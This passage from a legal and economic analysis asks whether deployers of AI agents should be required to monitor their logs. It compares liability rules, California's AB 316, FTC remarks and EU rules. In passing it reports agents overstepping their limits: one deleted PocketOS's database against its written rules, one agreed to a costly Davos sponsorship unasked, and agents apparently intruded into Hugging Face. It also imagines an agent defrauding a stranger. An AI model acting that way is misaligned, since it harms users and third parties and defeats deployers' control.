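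Other rules limit what employers may read. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an engineer's messages on a work account, including some to his brother and fiancée, and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to protect his privacy because its courts had not properly examined whether the company had warned him about the monitoring, how far the monitoring went, or whether a less intrusive method would have been enough. New York State requires private employers to give new staff written notice if they monitor email or internet use.

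These rules restrict monitoring but don't forbid it. The firm could promise to use the log to check the agent rather than the office manager, but that promise may be hard to keep. If the agent ordered the corrosive fluid and the manager approved the order two seconds later, the firm can't investigate the agent's mistake without also investigating the manager's.

A statute requiring monitoring would remove part of the conflict with the GDPR, which lets an organisation process personal data when the law obliges it to. The organisation would still have to collect no more than it needed. If a court instead established the duty only after an accident, the organisation would have had much less to rely on when deciding what to record.

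### How liability can punish a firm for looking

Monitoring also produces evidence against the firm that pays for it. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) analyses this problem for companies that are liable for their employees' wrongdoing. Monitoring deters some employees, because they expect the company to catch them. But it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the wrongs that employees still commit, and the company then has to pay for them. If the second effect is larger, the company saves money by monitoring less, even when more monitoring would benefit society.

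Suppose a company's employees commit ten wrongs a year, and the company pays $100,000 for each one that comes to light. Without monitoring, outsiders discover 20 per cent, so the company expects to pay $200,000. Monitoring halves the number of wrongs to five, but its records mean that 80 per cent of them come to light. The company now expects to pay $400,000, plus the cost of the monitoring, even though it has prevented half the harm.

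Excusing any company with a good monitoring programme would solve this problem, but courts would have to judge whether each programme was good enough, and an excused company would pay nothing for the harm its monitoring failed to prevent. Arlen and Kraakman favour combining the two kinds of rule, so that a company stays liable but pays less if it monitored properly and reported what it found. In the example, if the penalty for such a company fell to $25,000, it would expect to pay $100,000, so it would gain by monitoring.

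Reducing what a firm owes because it kept good records suits fines better than compensation. A regulator can cut a fine without hurting anyone, but if a court cut the visitor's damages, the visitor would bear the loss.

A deployer also can't count on monitoring to deter an AI agent the way it deters an employee. If the deployer finds most mistakes too late to stop them and never changes the agent's instructions or permissions, monitoring mainly provides a record of what the agent did wrong and when.

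A deployer's incentive not to monitor is weakest when the victim will discover the harm anyway. A visitor who burns a hand knows about it whether or not the firm keeps a log. The incentive is strongest when the harm is hidden, such as when an agent sends one customer's details to another or routinely quotes higher prices to people from certain neighbourhoods. Monitoring is especially valuable to these victims because they may never find out unless someone reads the log.

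### Whether deployers would record less

A duty to read whatever logs exist would strengthen the purchasing firm's incentive to log less. The firm could avoid most of the work by recording only bare actions, and with the default settings described earlier, it could do so without deleting anything or making a decision. A duty to keep a minimum log as well would prevent the firm from recording so little, although it might then record only the minimum.

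Some lawyers who defend trucking companies think that recording less is a mistake even for the company. *Ignoring telematics data could expose fleets to nuclear verdicts*, an article in the trade publication Today's Trucking, quotes the attorney Doug Marcello on the "discovery fallacy", the industry's term for the belief that collecting less data reduces a fleet's legal exposure. He described a case in which a driver for a flooring company with four trucks drifted off the road at about 2 a.m. and hit a man who had pulled onto the shoulder. The man received no treatment, but the jury awarded $26 million. Marcello attributed the size of the award to a speed-monitoring device that the company had installed and then ignored.

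The case shows the danger of collecting data and not using it, but it doesn't show that collecting less would have been worse. Without the device, the jury would have had no ignored speed data to hear about. Marcello argues more persuasively that lawyers already know how many other records a fleet has, including hours of service and maintenance, so a fleet can't avoid scrutiny by leaving out one kind. That argument is weaker for the purchasing firm, because no equivalent federal rule requires it to record what its agent does. Marcello was also giving one defence lawyer's view of the jury's reasons, at a conference run by a company that sells fleet-monitoring systems.

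Courts can penalize missing records by drawing an adverse inference, assuming that a record would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. Yao (2026) proposes this for AI agents in *Acting with AI*. The developer or deployer that controls the logging would have to preserve tamper-evident records of instructions, tool calls and approvals. If the records were missing or selective, a court could treat that as evidence of a defective design, draw an adverse inference, or require the defendant to disprove the claim. Yao argues for this because the party most likely to be sued also controls the main evidence.

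American law does not yet go that far. Under the federal rule on lost electronic records, a judge may tell a jury to presume that a record was unfavourable only if a party had a duty to preserve it for litigation and lost it intending to deprive the other side of it. The rule can apply to a firm that deletes its log after the visitor complains, but not to one that never switched the log on. An adverse inference for records that never existed would therefore need new law or a prior duty to create them, so it can support a duty to log but can't replace one.

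A deployer may also want the log for its own defence. Yao discusses a man who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The log would show whether he had authorised spending on that scale and whether the software had asked him to confirm it. Losey similarly argues that good records can clear a company when the claims against it are exaggerated. Careless deployers, however, have a reason not to keep logs, because the records could be used against them.

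### Protection for problems a firm finds itself

Lawmakers can also protect companies that look for their own mistakes. Arlen and Kraakman note that some American states made companies' environmental audit reports privileged, which limits their use as evidence. Aviation has a more developed system of protection.

Many airlines routinely download each flight's recorded data and use software to search it for signs of trouble, such as a landing approach that was too fast or too steep. In the United States, an airline can ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve its programme. The airline must then correct the problems it finds, and it shares summary data with the agency. In return, the FAA promises not to use the data to penalise the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. To protect crews' privacy, typically only a "gatekeeper", often a representative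 of the pilots' union, can connect a flight's data to its crew.

A duty to monitor can come with protection from punishment. International standards require operators of large airliners to analyse their flight data through a programme that is non-punitive and protects the people whose data it uses. A law on AI agents could likewise require deployers to review their logs and bar regulators from fining them for mistakes they find, report and fix.

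The FAA's promise does not stop passengers from suing, and American courts have disagreed about whether related safety records are privileged. After a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal court in Florida recognised a limited privilege for pilots' reports of their own mistakes. After a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, another federal court refused to recognise one. A deployer that received only the regulatory protection could still have to disclose its reviewers' notes in a lawsuit.

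Extending the protection to lawsuits would help deployers but disadvantage the people their agents injure. A compromise would protect the firm's analysis but not the log. The visitor could then see that the agent had ordered the wrong fluid and when the alert appeared, but not the memo in which an employee criticised the firm's safeguards. This would encourage candid reviews, although it would not help a firm that mainly feared disclosing the log.

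### Small deployers

Some monitoring costs are the same however much an agent does. Someone has to choose the software, connect it to the agent, set the thresholds and decide who responds. The break-even formula leaves these costs out, so it makes monitoring look equally affordable for firms of every size. Suppose they come to $20,000 a year for any firm. The purchasing firm's agent takes 7.3 million actions a year, and the software catches about 58 harmful ones, so the fixed cost adds about $340 per catch. At a smaller firm whose agent takes 73,000 actions a year, the software would catch a harmful one about every 20 months, and the fixed cost would add about $34,000 per catch.

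Round-the-clock human monitoring is even harder for a small firm. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees. At $50 an hour, that costs about $438,000 a year, whether the agent takes 200 actions a day or 20,000. A five-person business can't do this. It could instead stop the agent from placing orders when the office is closed, or have software hold flagged orders until morning. The delay would also cost money, but much less than a night shift.

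Small deployers already get some allowance under the Hand formula. A firm whose agent does little will usually cause less harm in a year, so the same fixed monitoring cost is more likely to exceed the harm it averts. But the allowance depends on the risk rather than the number of employees. If a two-person company lets its agent order dangerous chemicals, preventing one mistake could justify the whole expense. Juries may not make any allowance for size, since the company that faced the $26 million verdict had only four trucks.

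A statute that required the same monitoring of every deployer would remove even this flexibility. Some small firms would return their agents' work to people, who also order the wrong product and are logged in less detail. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting low-risk tasks, but an exemption based only on a firm's size would also cover the chemical buyers.

Vendors could spread the fixed costs of monitoring across their customers. If a company that rents agents to 10,000 small firms built one monitor for all of them, $2 million of development would cost each firm $200. The company could also compare logs across customers and notice that a supplier was sending many firms the same fraudulent invoice, a pattern no single customer could see. But it would hold detailed records of thousands of firms' purchases and staff. It would also need each customer to describe a normal order, since a fluid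 that would be a dangerous mistake at one firm might be what another meant to buy.

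## Liability for agents' harm without a duty to monitor

Monitoring costs vary so much between firms that a court could easily require too much of one deployer and too little of another. The main alternative to a duty to monitor is to make deployers pay for whatever harm their AI agents cause and let them decide how much to monitor them. The purchasing firm, for example, could read the log, block hazardous orders or just buy insurance.

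This view accepts that deployers should lose the old excuse that they could not see or reach those acting for them. It rejects premise 4, because it would leave a deployer that could easily prevent harm free not to, as long as it compensated the victims. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot remove the risk that AI agents will injure outsiders. That question makes the view attractive, because under negligence the victims bear whatever harm remains after deployers have taken reasonable care.

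### The economic case for strict liability

The standard economic argument comes from Steven Shavell's 1980 article *Strict Liability versus Negligence*. Suppose the purchasing firm has three options for a month's orders, with these invented figures:

| Precaution | Cost to the firm | Expected harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Software reviews the orders | $300 | $400 | $700 |
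| Software and a clerk both review them | $650 | $250 | $900 |

A strictly liable firm pays for both the precaution and the harm, so it chooses software review, which has the lowest total cost. A firm facing a negligence rule will make the same choice if the court correctly decides that reasonable care means software review. But if the court wrongly requires a clerk too, the firm will hire one, because both precautions together cost $650, less than the $700 it would pay in review costs and damages without the clerk. Hiring the clerk wastes $200. If the court wrongly decides that no review is necessary, the firm will do nothing, and its victims will bear $1,000 of harm.

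Under strict liability, the court only has to decide whether the agent caused the harm and how large the harm was. It doesn't need to know what any precaution costs. This matters for AI agents because many useful precautions, such as how carefully an employee worded the agent's instructions, are hard for a court to observe. The firm also gains from finding a cheaper precaution that no lawyer or judge has thought of. But if courts award too little for the harm, the firm will take too little care.

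Shavell's other point concerns how much people do something, as well as how carefully they do it. Suppose the agent saves the firm $500 a month in wages, and employees placing the same orders would harm nobody. Under negligence, the firm spends $300 on software review, owes no damages and comes out $200 ahead, so it uses the agent. But the agent still causes $400 of harm that the firm does not pay for, so using it produces a net loss of $200. A strictly liable firm would give the work back to its employees, or let the agent order only toner and paper. A duty to monitor, however well designed, would not give the firm this incentive to use the agent less.

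However, people other than the deployer may also benefit from the agent. If suppliers gained $300 a month from the agent ordering and paying promptly, using it would do $100 more good than harm, but a strictly liable firm would still stop using it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers negligence partly for this reason. He is concerned with companies that develop general-purpose models, whose benefits spread widely. This objection to strict liability is weaker for a purchasing agent, since most of the benefit goes to the firm that chose to use it.

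Strict liability can also make victims less careful. A supplier that received the same order four times in an hour might ship all four if it knew the firm had to pay for any loss. Shavell's remedy is to let the defendant argue that the victim was careless. Courts would then have to judge the supplier's care, but still not the firm's monitoring.

### Vicarious liability and agents with nothing to lose

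Alan Sykes explained in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984) why it can make sense for an employer to pay for wrongs it did not commit. If employees could always pay for the harm they caused, and could bargain freely over wages, it would matter little whether the law held them or their employer liable. A driver liable for accidents would ask for higher pay to cover them, so the employer would still bear the cost.

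Most employees cannot pay for a serious accident. Without vicarious liability, an employer would therefore profit from dangerous work without bearing its full cost, and would tend to do too much of it. Vicarious liability makes the employer bear that cost and lets it choose how to reduce accidents, such as through better recruitment, training, bonuses for safe work or closer supervision. This works less well if the employer can't tell how careful its employees are, because an employee who expects the employer to pay may be less careful than one who fears a lawsuit.

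An AI agent has no money, so Sykes's reason for making the employer pay applies more strongly to deployers. The objection about careless employees mostly doesn't apply, because a lawsuit against an AI agent would not deter it. The economic case for vicarious liability is therefore stronger for AI agents than for employees, even though the legal doctrine fits them less well.

An agent usually has two companies behind it, though, and either could pay for the harm. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) uses law and economics to argue that a liability system must account for how much control each person had. In Herbosch's examples, a driver who chooses to use a self-driving car accepts some of the risk, but a hospital patient who does not know the hospital is using AI has no say. In the patient's case, the question is how the developer and the hospital should answer for the harm. Herbosch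 thinks that AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that tort law needs targeted changes, mainly where systems are very complex or much of their benefit goes to other people.

A reasonable starting point is to divide the cost between the purchasing firm and its vendor according to what each controls. If the agent tends to confuse similar products, the vendor can correct this for all its customers at once. The firm decides whether the agent may order chemicals, and it knows which ones visitors might touch. The firm would have little reason to limit the agent's permissions if only the vendor paid. If the firm paid the whole bill, the vendor would lose money only when customers left or demanded better terms. If both are liable to the visitor who burned a hand and divide the bill between themselves, the visitor doesn't have to find out which company made the mistake.

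Sykes's reasoning about wages applies here too. If both companies can pay and negotiate, they can divide the losses by contract. But a five-person firm usually has to accept a large vendor's standard terms, so the law's initial division of losses matters more to it. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) proposes tracing responsibility through the human decisions that shaped a system, from the developer's choice of training goals to the deployer's instructions and safeguards. But he lists who owes what share among the questions that existing law has not settled.

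### Where the threat of paying fails

A deployer has less incentive to prevent harm that it could not fully pay for. Suppose a firm worth $1 million uses an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $20 million of harm. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, but the firm can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $1,000. It would therefore refuse to spend $5,000 on monitoring, even if that removed the whole risk. Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment proof problem".

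A negligence rule can sometimes give such a firm a reason to monitor when strict liability does not. Suppose monitoring costs $800 a year and halves the risk, which reduces expected harm by $10,000. Under strict liability, monitoring reduces the firm's expected loss only from $1,000 to $500, so the firm does not spend the $800. Under negligence, a firm that monitors as required owes nothing even if an accident happens, so spending the $800 eliminates the full $1,000 expected loss.

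A company facing bankruptcy may also take new risks. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused more harm than it can pay for and is waiting for the case to end. It may gamble on riskier projects that could earn enough to keep it in business, since further damages would make little difference to it. A deployer in the same position could cut its monitoring staff to save money at a time when its agents needed monitoring.

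Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would have to pay even if the deployer could not. But an insurer that charged every deployer the same premium would remove the incentive to be careful. To set a fair price, the insurer would have to know what the agent could do and how the deployer controlled it. It might therefore require logs, approval limits or regular reviews as a condition of cover, which would give the deployer a contractual duty to monitor even if tort law imposed none.

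Liability also fails when victims cannot trace their losses. If an agent leaks customers' details and only one victim in five finds out where the leak came from, a deployer that causes $10,000 of harm can expect to pay $2,000. A court could in theory award those who do sue five times their harm, but that would make concealing the leak even more profitable, and American courts generally require proof of serious misconduct before awarding punitive damages. Changing the liability rule would not remove the incentive to avoid looking for harm either. Ramakrishnan considers that incentive worse under strict liability in one respect and worse under negligence in another.

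Money cannot bring back someone who has died or make a patient's leaked medical history private again. A rule that lets a deployer choose between preventing harm and paying for it is hard to defend when the victim would still be much worse off after being paid. Strict liability would still encourage care if courts set damages high enough, but the victim might not be alive to receive them.

### Routes through American tort law

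American law does not generally make deployers strictly liable for their AI agents, but it does impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and must not be in common use. Some scholars would apply this rule to advanced AI. A court might accept that for an agent running a chemical plant, but could hardly do so for one ordering office supplies. As more businesses use AI agents, it also becomes harder to show that using them is uncommon.

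Vicarious liability is hard to apply to an AI agent because the agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort. Several scholars, including Lior, have proposed treating it like an employee anyway. Hilbert writes that agency law handles AI deployment "cleanly", but overstates *Mobley v. Workday* by citing it as a case in which a company was held liable as a principal. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination claim continue because Workday, which sells hiring software, might have acted as an agent of the employers. The alleged agent was a company rather than an AI system, and the judge did not decide that anyone was liable.

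Treating agents as employees would also be difficult because an employer normally pays only for wrongs within the scope of the job. Ramakrishnan imagines a user sending an AI agent to buy party supplies online. The agent starts an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds them. A court following the usual rule would probably find the fraud outside the scope of the agent's job, so the victim would recover nothing. In 1988 Sykes suggested asking instead whether the business had made the wrong more likely. Under that test, the user might well have to pay, since the agent would not have met the stranger if the user had not sent it shopping.

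Courts would also have to decide when an AI agent had been careless. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model wrongly tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If the model made up the answer, a court might compare it to a professional who invents facts. If it copied the answer from a faulty database its developer supplied, the court would have to decide whether the model should have trusted its developer. He thinks it would be absurd for the developer to escape liability because the model behaved reasonably, when the developer's carelessness over the database caused the poisoning.

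Product liability avoids these questions because it depends on whether the product was defective. It works better against the purchasing firm's vendor than against the firm, which only used the agent. It generally requires that someone sold or distributed a product, so it would fit the intrusion into Hugging Face poorly, since OpenAI was running those agents in its own tests. In most American states, it also does not cover purely financial losses.

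Monitoring fits product liability especially poorly. Ramakrishnan discusses a developer whose employees review suspicious uses of its model. If they miss an attack, a lawyer would struggle to argue that the model's design was defective, since the mistake was in what people did after its release. If the company uses a separate AI system internally to do the reviewing, that system may not be part of any product the company has sold. A court hearing a negligence claim can instead ask whether the developer took reasonable care, including whether its automatic checks and human reviewers worked well together.

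### Inferring fault from the malfunction

Negligence would be hard to prove because the visitor would have to show what was wrong with the agent, or with the firm's supervision of it, and might need an expert to do so. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a model has behaved in a clearly flawed way, courts should let a jury infer that its developer was careless without further evidence. The jury could still decide for the developer.

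The proposal extends the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that ordinarily does not happen without it. In the classic English case from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who did not have to explain how it fell. Many American states have a similar rule for products that plainly malfunction.

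Ramakrishnan offers two ways to recognise a malfunction. A court could ask whether the model did something, such as fraud, that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it. Or it could ask whether the model violated a clear expectation of safety. He argues that victims need this help because few experts may be willing to testify against AI developers. He says the developers employ most of the leading experts, and that many outside experts have worked for them or depend on them for access to their models.

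This proposal concerns developers, and extending it to deployers would be harder. Hacking by a model suggests that its developer made a mistake in training or testing it, but it is weaker evidence of negligence by a small firm that rented the model to order supplies. One version of *res ipsa* also requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, whereas a deployer shares control with its vendor. *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944) offers a way around this requirement. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The California Supreme Court allowed an inference of negligence against all of them, leaving each to explain what had happened. A court could treat a vendor and a deployer the same way, since between them they usually hold the records.

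The parties would still argue over monitoring even with the inference. To rebut it, the purchasing firm would have to show that it had taken reasonable care, and the visitor's lawyer would reply that careful firms read their logs. The jury would again have to decide how much monitoring was enough. But the inference would make it riskier for a firm to have no record, because if the firm could not explain the order for the corrosive fluid, the jury would have only the malfunction as evidence.

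### California's AB 316 and the excuses that remain

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes a 2024 case in which a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's mistake. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, because the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It reached that result without considering whether an employee should have been reading the chatbot's conversations.

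California's legislature barred this kind of argument with AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the statute, which appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system alleged to have caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "used" extends the rule to deployers. The law was a precaution, since the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant that had succeeded with this defence.

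AB 316 does not create strict liability. The committee's analysis states that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims, and a group that supported the bill noted that it did not make cases easier to prove. Business groups had worried that courts might exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. In response, a September 2025 amendment clarified that defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". An AI agent is neither, so a defendant should not be able to assign part of the blame to the agent.

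The table below lists the excuses the purchasing firm could still use against the injured visitor in California and shows whether each would work if the firm were strictly liable instead.

| Excuse | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted on its own | Barred by AB 316 | Barred by AB 316 |
| The firm took reasonable care | Defeats the claim | No defence |
| Nobody could have foreseen this kind of harm | Usually defeats the claim | Sometimes defeats the claim |
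| The agent's order did not cause the injury | Defeats the claim | Defeats the claim |
| The vendor or the visitor was also at fault | May reduce what the firm pays | May reduce what the firm pays |

Foreseeability is likely to cause the most trouble. A firm is not allowed to defend itself by saying that its agent chose the corrosive fluid by itself, but it may argue that no sensible person would have expected a purchasing agent to make that choice. Both arguments can rest on the same evidence. A court could separate them by asking what the firm knew about how the agent had behaved before. If the log showed that the agent had confused cleaning products twice before, anyone who had read it could have foreseen the third mistake, and the court would again have to ask whether the firm should have been monitoring the agent.

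Blaming the vendor can also leave the visitor with less money. In California, defendants pay for losses such as pain and distress only in proportion to their own fault. If a jury put 70 per cent of the fault on a vendor that had gone out of business, the visitor would lose most of the damages for those losses.

### The Federal Trade Commission

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took a similar view at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that when a tool does what someone told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) quotes him as saying that "audit trails tell the real story". He meant that when companies had said a system escaped their control, the records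 later showed it following instructions.

That does not describe every incident. Brinsa points out that the agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke the written rules the company had given it, but used access it already had. A better comparison might be a power tool with a faulty guard, where we would ask who supplied it and who left it running. Responsibility would still fall on the companies rather than the agent, but establishing it would require more than a record of the agent's instructions.

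The remarks matter because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and Ferguson wants to use that power rather than wait for new laws. Zweifel-Keegan cites reports that the agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, including their controls on agents. He also reads the comment on audit trails as creating "a de facto federal standard" under which companies will need permanent, detailed logs. A chairman's answer at a conference can't create a legal standard, though it may persuade careful companies to act as if one existed. A company could also meet such a standard by keeping logs that nobody reads until the FTC asks for them.

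Ferguson has also opposed making companies liable for everything their technology makes possible. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He thought a provider should be liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a customer would use its tool to break the law, so his position still depends partly on what a company knew. The FTC dropped its order against Rytr in December 2025.

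### European rules for manufacturers and deployers

The European Union has moved closer to strict liability, but mainly for manufacturers. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

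The directive also makes proof easier. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. They must also presume one if the product caused the damage through an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. This resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal but goes further, because the manufacturer has to disprove the defect, whereas he would only let the victim's case reach a jury.

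If the purchasing firm were in Lyon, the burned visitor could claim under the directive against the company that made the agent, and sometimes against its importer or distributor, but usually not against the firm. A deployer counts as a manufacturer only in special circumstances, such as when it builds the agent for its own use, sells it under its own name, or substantially modifies it outside the original maker's control. Setting a spending limit or writing ordinary instructions would probably not be a substantial modification. The firm would still be subject to national tort law, under which liability in most cases depends on fault.

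The directive's drafters focused on manufacturers because manufacturers design the product and can correct it. A manufacturer that still controls a product after sale remains liable for some defects that appear later, including those caused by a missing safety update. This gives an agent's vendor a reason to watch how its system behaves in use. But the directive compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, and certain damage to property and data. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have claimed under it, and neither could a supplier that lost money on a mistaken order.

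The European Commission had proposed a companion law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have applied directly to deployers. It covered fault-based claims, and one provision dealt with businesses that failed to monitor a high-risk AI system as instructed. Suppose an employer used such a system to sort job applications and ignored an instruction to check its rejections every week. A rejected applicant would have had to prove that failure and show that it had probably influenced the decision and that the decision had harmed them. The court would then have presumed that the failure caused the system's output, unless the employer proved otherwise.

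This would have solved the problem of proving that someone reading the log would have prevented the harm, which is what makes an unread log so hard to use in court. But the applicant would still have had to prove a failure to meet a duty to monitor, and that duty was to come from the EU's AI Act. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

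The European Parliament had suggested a scheme much closer to liability without a duty to monitor. In a 2020 resolution, it called for businesses that operate high-risk AI systems to be strictly liable, with compulsory insurance and a cap of €2 million for death or injury. They could not have escaped liability by showing that they had been careful, for instance by monitoring the system, or that the AI had acted autonomously. For other AI systems, a business could have avoided liability by proving that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and kept it updated. The Commission did not adopt this scheme.

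### Whether liability can replace the duty

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared making people pay after an accident with telling them in advance what to do. He thought liability works better when the people running an activity know more about its risks than a regulator could. It also costs less to administer, because courts act only when something goes wrong. Rules set in advance work better when those responsible could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

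On the first test, the purchasing firm is a good candidate for liability alone. It knows what it normally buys and can judge better than an official whether a clerk or a spending limit would catch a bad order. If it can pay and its victims know who injured them, strict liability would make a legal duty to read the log unnecessary. The firm would read the log whenever reading cost less than the harm it prevented, and would also stop giving the agent work too dangerous to be worthwhile.

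The case for a duty is much stronger where an agent holds thousands of people's private records, or where a small company's agent could do more damage than the company is worth. Those deployers can expect to pay for only a fraction of the harm, so they will monitor too little unless someone requires it. A duty limited to them would cover far fewer deployers than premise 4 does, and it would depend on the size of the possible harm and the chance of being sued rather than on the ability to watch.

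Even where strict liability works well, it needs a duty to keep logs. The visitor would no longer have to prove that the firm was careless, but would still have to prove that the agent ordered the fluid. The log may be the only proof for someone whose insurance application an agent wrongly rejected, or whose details it sent to a stranger.

A deployer that meets either duty should still have to pay for the harm its agents cause. A regulator can require only what it knows about and can check, so a firm that does the minimum may still have ignored a risk that only it could see. Strict liability gives the firm a reason to deal with that risk too. Most deployers now face liability for negligence instead, so a court must still decide whether reasonable care included monitoring.

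## Monitoring duties already in law and what one for AI agents could require

Legislators and regulators have sometimes imposed monitoring duties in advance instead of leaving the question to a court. The EU's AI Act will require some deployers to monitor their systems. Financial regulators tell firms how to control programs that trade on their own, and Germany and California regulate the people who oversee driverless vehicles remotely. These rules differ on what triggers the duty, who must act and how fast, so they offer several models for a duty covering AI agents.

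### What the AI Act asks of deployers

Article 26(5) of the Act requires the deployer of a "high-risk" AI system to monitor it "on the basis of the instructions for use". The provider writes those instructions, so it largely decides what the deployer must look for. Suppose the provider of a program that ranks job applicants tells employers to compare the rejection rates of men and women every week. An employer that uses the program must then do so. If the provider recommends only "regular checks", the employer's duty is equally vague.

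The deployer must also act on what it finds. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, if a deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities "without undue delay". After a serious incident, such as a death, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The article doesn't give either deadline in hours.

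Article 26(6) requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is short compared with the two or three years an injured person often has to sue. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, so a firm whose vendor holds the logs may have nothing to keep. The American trucking rule is stricter because it also counts documents that a carrier could obtain.

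A deployer must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, though it can organise its staff as it likes. Banks and other financial institutions satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial-services law. The Act allows fines for breaches of article 26 of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

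The article does not list what would prove that a deployer had monitored its system. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof. It recommends evidence that names the reviewer and shows what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where problems are escalated, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

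### The agents it leaves out, and the new dates

Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, not on how freely it acts. The law firm Cooley lists employment decisions, education, law enforcement, credit, insurance, biometrics and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a toy or a medical device.

Ordering office supplies is not on the list, so the purchasing firm would owe no duty under article 26. Neither would a company whose agent moves millions between the company's own bank accounts or writes code, like the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. These agents can do far more damage in a minute than a program that ranks job applicants, but the Act's drafters were thinking mainly about dangerous products and decisions that affect people's rights.

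An agent can become high-risk if its deployer gives it a new task. If the office manager told the purchasing agent to rank job applicants, the firm would be using it for a purpose the Act lists as high-risk. The Act might also treat the firm as the provider, which has heavier obligations, because the firm had changed the agent's purpose.

The European Union narrowed the category of safety components in a 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment explains that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant only for automation, convenience or helping users. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that a component still qualifies as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety.

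The same regulation postponed the duties in article 26. They were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. No deployer owes these duties yet. The legislators delayed them mainly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission wanted to tie the start to the readiness of those standards, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

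Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For AI agents, much will depend on what counts as a significant change, because a vendor may replace the model behind an agent several times a year without renaming the product.

### Rules for automated trading

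Automated trading is the closest working precedent for a general duty to monitor AI agents. A trading program spends its firm's money, places orders far faster than anyone can read them, and can hurt people who never dealt with the firm when it makes mistakes. European regulators mainly required firms to monitor their automated trading, while American regulators mainly required them to block bad orders.

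*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires an investment firm, during the hours it is sending orders, to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorderly trading. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this monitoring, and so must either the firm's risk managers or a separate risk-control team. The separate team must not report to the trader and must be able to challenge them. An outside company may do that team's monitoring.

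The firm's systems must produce an alert within five seconds of the event. According to the parallel rules for trading venues (on EUR-Lex), alerts need to be almost instantaneous to be effective. The deadline for people is looser: the firm must have a process for acting "as soon as possible" after an alert, which may include withdrawing from the market. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must test its contact arrangements, including those for outside working hours. Article 12 of the same Commission regulation also requires a "kill functionality" that lets the firm cancel all its unexecuted orders at once.

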